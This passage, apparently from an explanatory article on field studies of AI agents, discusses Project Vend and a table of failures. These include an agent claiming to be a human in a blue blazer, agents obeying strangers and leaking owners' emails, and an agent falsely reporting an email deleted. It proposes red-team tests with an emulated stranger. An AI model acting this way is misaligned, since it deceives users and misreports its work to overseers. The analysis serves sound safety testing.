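| San Francisco shop | Humans reviewed and carried out the dismissal | Less risk to employees |

The third column is a judgement because nobody ran the same agents under ordinary conditions. The condition in the second row comes from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and the one in the last row comes from Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026).

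Project Vend was also partly simulated. The wholesaler was fictional, and the agent had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack. It noticed some of these discrepancies around the time it began claiming to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver goods by hand. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode, so the set-up may have contributed as much as the task of running a shop.

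### Assumptions nobody had listed

Despite these faults, field studies can reveal failures that nobody has thought of, which planned tests can't. A simulated customer, for example, invents a vote only if the simulator happens to produce one. Anthropic says it opened a real shop partly because simulations can show only so much, and that the shop exposed a great variety of situations nobody had expected.

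| Unstated assumption | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Whoever gives an order has the authority to give it | Agents sent strangers their owners' emails |
| A report of what other people agreed to is true | An invented vote changed who was in charge |
| The agent has a record of what it has already done | The café ordered supplies it didn't need |
| The agent's account of its own work is accurate | A "deleted" email was still in the mailbox |
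| Different accounts belong to different parties | About 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million Moltbook agents |

The six assumptions listed for the purchasing agent leave out most of these. They cover dishonest sellers and careless approvals, but not a stranger who sends the agent an order in the user's name, or an agent that reports a refund it never received.

One case is enough to add an assumption to the list, even if the total number of runs is unknown. A developer can then test that assumption, for instance by having an emulated stranger claim that the user has raised the budget to $900. Repeating the test 300 times would give an estimate of the failure rate for that trick, which the original case could not provide.
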